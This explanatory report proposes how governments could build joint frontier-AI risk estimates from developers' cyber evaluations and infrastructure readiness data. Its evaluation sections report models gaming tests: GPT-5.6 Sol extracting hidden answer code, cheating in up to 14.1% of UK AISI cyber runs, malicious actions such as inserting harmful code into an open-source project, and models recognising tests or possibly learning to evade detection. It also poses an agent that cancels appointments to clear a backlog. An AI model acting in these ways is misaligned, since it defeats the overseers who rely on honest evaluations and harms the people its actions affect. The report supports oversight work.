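# Joint government estimates of frontier AI risk: combining developers' evaluations with deployers' readiness

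## What a joint estimate of AI risk is

A joint government estimate of frontier AI risk is one official judgement, shared by several agencies, of how likely the most capable AI models are to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. The evidence for it is usually split between the companies that build the models, which know most about what the models can do, and the organisations that use the models or could suffer from someone else's use of them, which know most about how well they would cope. Governments already produce parts of such an estimate, but none appears to have published a whole one as of early December 2026.

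A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a *developer* is a company that trains such models. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a frontier model in its own work or services, such as an insurer that uses one to handle claims. An *operator* is an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, such as a hospital, bank or water utility, whether or not it uses AI. The roles overlap. A bank that runs its call centre on a frontier model is both an operator and a deployer, and a developer whose engineers work with its own models is also a deployer.

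For an estimate to be joint, the agencies that test models and the agencies that know the state of the country's defences must endorse the same judgement. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending their networks. In the United States, the Commerce Department tests models through its centre CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA) designates some models as *covered frontier models* under Executive Order 14409 because of their cyber capabilities.

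### Capability and risk

A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as hacking or biology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm to people and the severity of that harm. Both depend on more than the model, so a capability evaluation alone does not measure risk.

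Suppose a model can turn a newly announced software flaw into a working break-in within hours, and a bank and a clinic both run the flawed software. The bank installs the fix after three days. The clinic takes three months, because it has one part-time technician and a scanner that stops working whenever anyone updates its computer. The clinic therefore stays open to attack for about thirty times as long, even though the model's test score is the same in both cases. The harm is also harder to undo at the clinic, since backups can restore a day of bank transactions but not a missed diagnosis. The bank and the clinic differ in *readiness*, meaning how well a deployer or operator can prevent, notice, contain and recover from harm involving AI.

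Even a very good evaluation leaves this gap open. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from its hardest cyber test to date in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network where testers can safely stage attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. The designers had not planted a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

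That result is about as clear as findings about capability get, but it is harder to draw conclusions about risk from it. UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests and warned in the summary of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment. The range had automated protection but no security team watching it, and a misconfigured router let the models start further inside the network than the testers intended. A real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the network, and then avoid detection by the security staff on duty or act before they could respond.

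The test may also have understated the danger. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The same perfect score could therefore overstate the danger to a company with an alert security team and understate it for a company with neglected servers. To learn which kind of company is more common, a government needs someone to examine the companies, because more testing of the model won't show it.

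The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. FAS argues that analysts should often study the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines around a model, and that most failures will come from how organisations embed models in real systems.

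### Misuse and malfunction

Frontier models can do harm by two routes, and readiness means something different on each.

In *misuse*, a person uses a model to harm others. A criminal gang might use a model to help it break into a hospital that has never bought an AI product, so the readiness that matters is the target's. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, listed the weaknesses they expect AI to exploit best. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* gives the list as legacy systems, slow patching, unnecessary internet connections, weak controls on identity and access, and a lack of planning before incidents. These are all weaknesses of targets, and a government can't learn how common they are by testing models.

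In *malfunction*, a model exceeds its instructions inside a deployer's own systems, and nobody need intend harm. For example, an AI agent told to clear a hospital's appointment backlog might cancel the appointments because that is the fastest way to clear it and the agent has permission to edit the calendar. The relevant readiness is the deployer's, and it depends on how much access the deployer granted, whether anyone reads the logs, and whether a person can stop the agent and restore the records. FAS observes that a human in the loop helps only if that person can actually exercise judgement.

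The category runs from ordinary accidents to loss of control over a highly autonomous system. At a roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025, summarised in FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), invited experts forecast that loss of control would appear more as sustained patterns of behaviour that are hard to detect, interrupt or reverse than as isolated errors. Exposure is growing regardless of how the models behave. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard against the risks.

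An estimate has to assess the two routes separately because an organisation can be ready for one and unprepared for the other. A water utility that uses no AI faces no risk from a malfunction of its own, but it still faces considerable risk from misuse. A bank may patch its servers within hours and still give an AI agent far more access to its payment systems than the job requires. Sometimes the routes combine. If an agent gets out of its deployer's systems and into a third party's, the damage depends first on whether the deployer could contain it and then on the third party's defences.

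### What each party knows

The developer can test unreleased versions of a model, knows which safeguards it has fitted, and can monitor its own service for abuse. But it cannot see whether a county hospital has ever tried restoring its backups, and it has no dealings with most of the organisations an attacker might target. Where no law compels it to share what it knows, the developer is a *cooperative source*, a company that supplies information voluntarily and can stop doing so.

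Deployers know which jobs they have given the model and what would stop without it, but few can test it for dangerous capabilities. Most infrastructure organisations buy AI rather than build it, as the British technology trade association techUK points out in its December 2026 paper, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. An operator that uses no AI knows its ageing equipment and manual fallbacks better than any outsider, but it may learn what a new model can do from news reports.

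Governments can see across sectors. They receive incident reports from many organisations, hold secret intelligence about who intends to attack, and can run their own tests, as UK AISI does. But they lack basic information about where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it. A map of this is the first of techUK's four requests to government and regulators. Without one, an agency can say very little about malfunction, though it can still say something about misuse, since attackers can reach organisations that have no AI.

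### The decisions an estimate serves

One decision is when to release a new model, and to whom. The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with the time. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them outside the developer's control. Haigh, citing UK AISI, puts these models four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Holding back one company's model therefore gives defenders only limited time. A three-month delay may help a great deal if hospitals need ten weeks to install a fix, but it helps much less if they need two years to replace old equipment. In that case, funding for new equipment matters more.

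Defenders can also get a model before the public does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up Project Glasswing to help organisations that build or maintain critical systems use frontier AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) urges the federal government to boost such efforts so that infrastructure operators adopt AI-enabled defences faster than the threats emerge. Deciding which operators come first requires knowing which are most exposed and which have no staff able to use the model.

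Governments face a similar ranking problem when they spend on defence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that, according to most assessments, China either already has comparable cyber models or is slightly less than a year from having them. That timeline gives a finance ministry reason to hurry but no basis for choosing between water utilities and hospitals. Comparing each sector's readiness with the same set of capabilities would show which to prioritise.

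Agencies also issue public warnings. Haigh advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and treat it as probably out of date. Following such advice takes far more work than issuing it, so an agency that gives it needs to be able to explain why the risk has changed and for whom.

### Documents that resemble it

A joint estimate of AI risk differs from a *licence*, which is a legal permission. An official might well read the estimate before granting a licence, but the estimate itself permits nothing and binds nobody. It also differs from a *safety certificate*, which attests that a product met a standard when someone examined it. A certificate doesn't account for later changes in risk, which can occur even if the model stays the same. The risk can rise because criminals learn to use the model or deployers connect it to more of their systems, and it can fall because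 operators patch their systems.

A *company's own risk report* covers that company's models, and the company writes it. Industry's reading of the evidence is worth considering, but it can differ from the government's. In June 2026 a witness for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, told Congress that the cyber capabilities of current models followed a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. The testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, accepted that the models pose credible risks to critical infrastructure but said much could be done to manage them. Six months later the NCSC titled its post on Zero Energy *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). These descriptions may both be right, because they concern different models and a steep trend can look like a sudden jump over a short period. An operator setting next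 year's security budget would still want to know which one its government endorses.

A *threat assessment* of foreign states describes what adversaries intend and are able to do. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) interprets the American intelligence agencies as saying that AI magnifies existing threats. That may be a fair account of the adversaries, but it does not cover whether a magnified threat would get through a given hospital's defences, or the risk that AI malfunctions without any adversary involved.

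### Authority, and what governments have published

An estimate can reasonably be called authoritative if the agencies holding the evidence agree on the judgement, a reader with the right clearance can trace each claim to that evidence, and the agencies openly correct the estimate when it turns out to be wrong. The term should not imply that the estimate is certain to be right. It also helps to separate *likelihood* (how probable an event is) from *confidence* (how good the evidence for that judgement is), because an agency may think an attack probable on weak evidence, and its readers need to know both.

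The British publications of December 2026 come closest to a joint estimate. In the NCSC's companion post to UK AISI's test results, Haigh wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This judgement combines capability with readiness, but as Help Net Security reports it, it includes no figure, so the share could be one network in fifty or one in two. It also covers only cyber misuse, and the NCSC published it separately, whereas both bodies would sign a joint estimate.

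Britain's record on correcting errors is better. UK AISI disclosed the router fault itself and plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This openness matters because capability evidence can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. According to a summary by Fattahi (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review backed by more than 30 countries, found that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use.

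Other official documents cover only one half of a joint estimate or address the second only in part. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers capability. It records, for example, that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, having managed only apprentice-level ones in 2023. An NCSC assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027 treats the danger as dependent on defences. It predicts a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It also describes a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but this assumes that defences lag or stay as they are. Australia's 2026 Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review starts with infrastructure. It calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier" for sectors including energy, water, banking and health, according to *Critical Infrastructure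 AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026). In the United States, a presidential task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October 2026 with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has not yet published a report.

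## Collecting and checking the developers' evaluations

Most of what outsiders know about a new frontier model's abilities comes from its developer, or from testers to whom the developer gave access. An official who has to turn that material into the capability half of a joint estimate (an *estimator*, for short) has five jobs:

1. List the models that matter, including those that companies use only internally.
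2. Request each test result together with the conditions of the test.
3. Grade where the result came from.
4. Repeat the most important tests.
5. Turn each result into a range.

No government appears to have published a procedure of this kind, though government and independent testers already do parts of the work.

### Listing the models

The list needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. That includes the leading open-weight models, which are only months behind. But a model can be average overall and unusually good at hacking, so an estimator should also add any model with a striking result in a single dangerous area.

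The list should also include models that a company uses only internally, because someone could steal an unreleased model, or it could malfunction inside the developer's own network. OpenAI accepts this principle. Its safety rules, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the testing non-profit METR, require safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it.

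Each entry also has to identify the *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model from one point in its training. In spring 2026 UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and got noticeably better results from the newer one, so an entry that gave only the model's name would cover two systems of different strength. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that large jumps in capability do not always need a new model release.

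### Requesting results with their conditions

Companies rate the danger of their models on their own scales, and the same word can mean different things. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model can reach Microsoft's "High" by helping an expert develop a new threat, or by helping someone with a science education develop a known one. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve company policies it compared in December 2025, and only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. An estimator can't combine the ratings directly, so the request to developers has to cover the results behind them.

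A ready-made checklist exists for that request. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about a test, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They group the items under six headings:

- the threat that the test bears on, and the score that would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- how the testers built and graded the test
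- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities
- the scores, with the number of runs and the uncertainty
- how people perform on the same test
- what the developer concludes, what would prove it wrong, and who disagreed

The checklist is for biology and chemistry benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could tick every box for a badly designed test. Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report.

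The request matters because published reports often leave out basic facts about method. OpenAI, for example, changed the multiple-choice questions in a published test of laboratory knowledge to open-ended ones for its o3 model. That made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not safely compare the new scores with old ones without knowing exactly what had changed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which items developers would find hard to supply. An estimator should expect some items to be missing and record which ones.

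### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card, the report a developer publishes with a model | Which tests the developer ran and which safeguards it fitted | Abilities the developer did not look for or did not report |
| Company risk report | How the developer gets from test results to a view of the danger | Whether outsiders with the same evidence would agree |
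| Government test of a model the developer supplies | Performance on tests the developer did not design | Later checkpoints, and tasks outside the test |
| Test of a version with safeguards off | What an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Third-party review | The view of people who do not sell the model | Whatever the contract keeps from them or stops them publishing |

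System cards are the easiest to get, and their claims need the most checking. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes testing the model against jailbreaks (ways of getting round its safeguards) from earlier rounds, and then attacking it with newer automated methods. These tests are useful evidence of effort, but they cannot show how the model would fare against a method OpenAI did not try. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers have been uneven in adopting such cards, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

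An estimator needs results with safeguards on and with safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if a developer reports only the results with safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it might prove once someone finds a jailbreak. Results with safeguards off, taken alone, exaggerate what an ordinary user can do. Suppose a model completes 80% of attack tasks with its safeguards off and 5% with them on. Almost all of the protection then comes from the safeguards, so the estimate depends heavily on how long they will keep working.

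The origin of a result deserves a grade of its own. A simple scale might run:

- **A:** a government body ran the test.
- **B:** an outside group ran it and could publish without the developer's approval.
- **C:** an outside group ran it, but the developer could block some of the findings.
- **D:** the developer ran it.

The grade describes an evaluation's independence, not its quality. UK AISI's Zero Energy test would get an A despite the faulty router, and a developer's own staff may be better than any outsider at drawing out their model's full capabilities. A low grade also reminds readers that the developer chooses which of its results to hand over.

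### Repeating the tests that matter

An estimator cannot repeat every test, so it should repeat those whose failure would change the estimate. These may cost less than expected. UK AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price of $168 cost roughly $2,000 before staff time. Once a government has paid for a good test, it can afford to run it on every new checkpoint.

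Repeating evaluations carries its own risk. CyberScoop reports that in one set of UK AISI cyber tests, two models took 19 malicious actions across 10 of 122 runs, including trying to insert harmful code into a real open-source project. The models had not escaped from a sealed environment. Mathur notes that UK AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy, which is safer but also removes tools that a real attacker would have.

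### One model, three time horizons

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To do this, it collects tasks and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model can keep running.

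In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR caught the model breaking the rules more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that broke the rules.

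| Treatment of the rule-breaking attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | No interval given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting the attempts as failures probably understates the model's honest ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks properly had it tried, while counting them as successes probably overstates it, because the model might have failed others. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the top of the interval is almost 900 times the bottom. In an earlier review, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,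 METR could still give a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

An estimator should not average the three figures. The longest tasks take about a day, so 71 hours and 270 hours are both far beyond anything METR tested. A defensible entry would be "at least 5 hours, upper end not measured", with a note that even the 5 hours depends on METR having caught the cheating.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own numbers and should be recorded separately from the failed measurement.

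METR had good access, including a version of the model without safeguards and the model's raw written reasoning. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review. It acknowledges, however, that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The evaluation therefore rates a C on the scale above.

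GPT-5.6 Sol is not unusual in breaking rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI found attempts to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of cyber test runs across five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. Asking the models afterwards was little help, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

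### Three attacks in ten, then six

UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model has to carry out a 32-step attack, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The model must explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

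In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the model became twice as good in a month. By the standard exact method for counts, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with anything from 26% to 88%. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, near 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

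Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, provides better evidence for the improvement. The April checkpoint could not complete it, while the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI cautioned that the April result did not necessarily show any weakness in attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network.

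These intervals cover only chance variation, not the difference between The Last Ones and a real company, which is probably the larger uncertainty. In the test, the model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders or defensive tools, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for cyber tests with active defenders.

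The 20-hour figure also needs care because it is an estimate. For a separate set of shorter tasks, UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third and used experts' guesses for the rest. A sentence such as "the model did 20 hours of expert work" would leave all of this out.

### How results mislead

A low score may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Doing so is called *elicitation*, and it includes good instructions, suitable tools and a large enough budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). UK AISI deliberately limits each attempt in its set of shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. On The Last Ones, an attempt may use 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. From the shorter tasks, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete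 with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months. A figure from this set, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, should go into an estimate only as evidence about the trend, because it is far too low as a measure of what an attacker with more money could do.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about being in an evaluation. Recognising a test weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of success. A model may obey its instructions because it is being tested, but if it breaks into a difficult network without cheating, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

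METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. It would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The difficulty with this argument is that few results would count as good news. METR says that tests before release cannot resolve the question, and that someone needs deep access to the developer's internal systems. Until someone has that access, an estimator should put low confidence in any finding that a model behaves well.

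Results that look comparable may come from different set-ups. UK AISI's April post reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks, but a later comparison in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts it at 68.6%. The same article reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI's May post reports 3 of 10. These gaps are small, but an estimator who mixed figures from different dates could mistake them for changes in the models.

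The word "hardened" causes a bigger difficulty. OpenAI's rules rate a model Critical for cyber if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But the model solved Zero Energy, a network that UK AISI also describes as hardened.

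These findings need not conflict. Zero Energy was small, with no real users or cloud services, and UK AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, as Help Net Security reports. Irregular's targets may have been harder. An estimator has to record which defences were running, because the adjective used to describe a target doesn't specify them.

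A benchmark can also become *saturated*, meaning that models score so close to 100% that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in two of Irregular's test suites, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. In a third suite, on evading detection, the two models were almost level at 52% and 51%. That suite can still measure progress, and it bears directly on whether a model could get past an alert security team.

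Harder tests may soon be saturated too. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), but a model solved it the first time UK AISI used it. A saturated test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. The Jakarta Post reports that UK AISI described its own result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

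### An intake record

An estimator can fit all of this on one page per result. The form below takes most of its entries from McCaslin and colleagues and adds entries for rule-breaking, origin and an expiry condition. The right-hand column applies the form to UK AISI's May 2026 result.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, name, checkpoint, who can use it | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint; ask Anthropic who has this version |
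| Purpose | The harm the test bears on | Misuse: an attack on a company network without human help |
| Test | Task, human time, source of the human time | The Last Ones, 32 steps, 20 hours by UK AISI's estimate |
| Conditions | Safeguards, tools, budget, starting point | Up to 100 million tokens; starts with network access; ask UK AISI about safeguards |
| Result | Successes and attempts | 6 of 10 |
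| Rule-breaking | Number of cases and how testers scored them | Ask UK AISI |
| Comparison | People or other models on the same test | Earlier checkpoint 3 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Range | Interval, and whether the top end is known | 26% to 88% on this test; a larger budget would probably raise the rate |
| Missing defences | What a real target would have | Active defenders, defensive tools, a cost for setting off alarms |
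| Origin | Grade A to D, and who could block publication | A; ask UK AISI about Anthropic's rights of review |
| Repetition | Who has repeated the test, and with what result | No outside repeat on record; ask UK AISI |
| Conclusion | The most the result supports, and any dissent | Can take over a small, weakly defended network once inside |
| Expiry | What would make the entry out of date | A new checkpoint, or a test with active defenders |

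## Measuring how ready deployers and infrastructure operators are

Estimators can hope to test every frontier model that matters because there are few of them, but there are too many infrastructure operators to inspect them all. The United States alone has tens of thousands of water systems, and most of what officials know about them comes from samples, records kept for other purposes, and the operators' own accounts.

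### Six things to observe

The six indicators below are narrow enough that an outsider could check the answer to each, whereas a hospital asked how ready it is overall will give an opinion.

| Indicator | What to measure | An answer that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI agents | The records, accounts and payments an agent can reach, read from the access settings | "Our policy is to give agents only the access they need" |
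| Logging | The share of an agent's actions, in a sample, that staff can reconstruct afterwards | "We keep logs" |
| Time to detect | Hours between a staged intrusion or agent error and the moment a person notices | The speed in the alarm vendor's brochure |
| Time to patch | Days between the release of a fix and its installation on the last affected machine | The average for machines that already have the fix |
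| Running without the system | Hours that staff can keep essential services going with it switched off | A binder of paper procedures |
| Tested recovery | The date of the last full restoration from backups, and how long it took | "We back up every night" |

Limits on agents help mainly against malfunction, and patching helps mainly against misuse. The other four help against both. For example, being able to work on paper for a week helps a clinic whether a criminal or its own AI agent has wrecked the appointment system.

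*Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) offers a standard for the first indicator. Joyce, who runs threat intelligence at Google, told a House subcommittee that organisations should keep agents in segmented environments, separated from the rest of the network, and give them no authority to raise their own permissions or contact untrusted networks. An inspector can confirm all of this from the settings.

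A pass mark for speed is harder to set. Joyce also warned that industry standards assume human response times, which are too slow against attacks run by AI agents. Google sells faster defences, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the test results also support it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours. A security team that takes a day to notice an intruder might satisfy its regulator and still be too late to stop such an attack.

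Some deployers could not fill in the first row of the table accurately. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the share of employees who frequently use AI tools at work rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and many use tools their employer has not approved. A manager who lists the company's AI systems in good faith may leave out these unapproved tools.

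### Four ways of finding out

The methods below run from the hardest to fake to the easiest.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live exercise | High: weeks of skilled work and some danger to live services | A few organisations | Too favourable if staff expect it or organisers spare the fragile systems |
| Outcome data, such as patching times | Low once software collects the data | Thousands of organisations | Leaves out organisations too poor or disorganised to keep records |
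| Audit | Moderate: days or weeks of an auditor's time | Dozens to hundreds | Favours good paperwork, especially if the organisation pays the auditor |
| Self-assessment | Very low | A whole sector | Flattering answers, honest ignorance, and silence from the weakest |

A live exercise comes first because it can expose problems nobody knew about. Staff may discover, for example, that the password for the backup system is stored on the server that has just failed, which an auditor reading the recovery plan would probably miss.

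Self-assessment ranks last among these methods, but estimators still need it because no other method covers a whole sector. Some answers are more credible than others. A utility that admits it has never restored its backups is probably telling the truth, unless it is applying for a grant and could gain by understating its readiness. A utility that claims to be fully ready may be too optimistic or badly informed.

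Banking supervisors have already combined the methods. In 2024 the European Central Bank ran a cyber stress test on 109 banks. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems, so the test covered recovery rather than defence. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted supporting documents. Supervisors also visited a sample of 28, which had to carry out a real recovery and prove that it had worked.

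The test's design would suit a joint estimate, although the test was not about AI. A supervisor could compare what the 28 banks claimed with how they performed to work out how far to discount the claims of the other 81, as long as the sample resembled the rest. This approach would be harder in water or health care, where operators are smaller, far more numerous and less used to supervisors who can demand a test.

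### How long patching takes

Patching times are the best available outcome data on readiness for cyber misuse. Most of the figures cover flaws listed in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these flaws in 2025. The security company Qualys, which supplied more than a billion records for the study, published further results in Abbasi (2026), *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

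| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Median time from detecting an instance to closing it | 9 days | 9 days |

The first row alone would suggest that defences were collapsing, and the last that nothing had changed. The rows probably differ because they count different things. An *instance* is one flaw on one machine. A hospital that patches 990 of its 1,000 computers within a week has closed 99% of its instances in that time, but it has not fully fixed the flaw, and an attacker can still exploit it on the other ten.

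The 9-day median may also leave out the worst cases, because an instance that is still open has no closing date to count. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) lists this problem, which statisticians call censoring, with others that affect patching data, such as long tails and disagreement over what counts as closed. Estimators who want to know how long attackers have to exploit a flaw should therefore use the time to a full fix, or the share of instances still open after a set number of days.

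Abbasi reports that organisations closed more instances in 2025 than in any previous year, but the number they faced had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The decline in 2025 therefore does not mean that defenders did less. About 9% of instances, or 47 million, have no near-term prospect of a fix. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. That conclusion helps Qualys sell its products, but the growth in the workload is a real problem regardless. If AI helps people find flaws faster, readiness can fall even while every organisation works as hard as before.

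General ratings of an organisation's security seem to predict little about how many flaws it fixes in the first week after CISA lists them. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) reports that 60% to 70% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue remain open on day seven, however mature the organisation. The best organisations may differ in what they do before the listing. Abbasi reports that defenders patched 63.7 million instances in 2025 before CISA had listed the flaw, and measuring from the listing date gives little weight to that work. Even so, these early fixes fell from 16.6% of the total to 12.1%.

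These data also have limits. They cover 2025, so they predate the latest frontier models, as Verizon acknowledges. Verizon found that exploited flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches, but patching would not have stopped the other 69% at the point of entry. The records presumably come from organisations that scan their networks for flaws, which a clinic with one part-time technician may not do.

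Public records of attacks need checking too. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, set out to measure how long attackers use a flaw before a fix exists. In their first measurement, 40% of the supposed start dates of exploitation were actually the dates when somebody published attack code. They could find and correct the mistake because they had linked every figure to the record behind it. A government that collects readiness data should keep the same kind of links.

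### Do readiness indices measure organisations?

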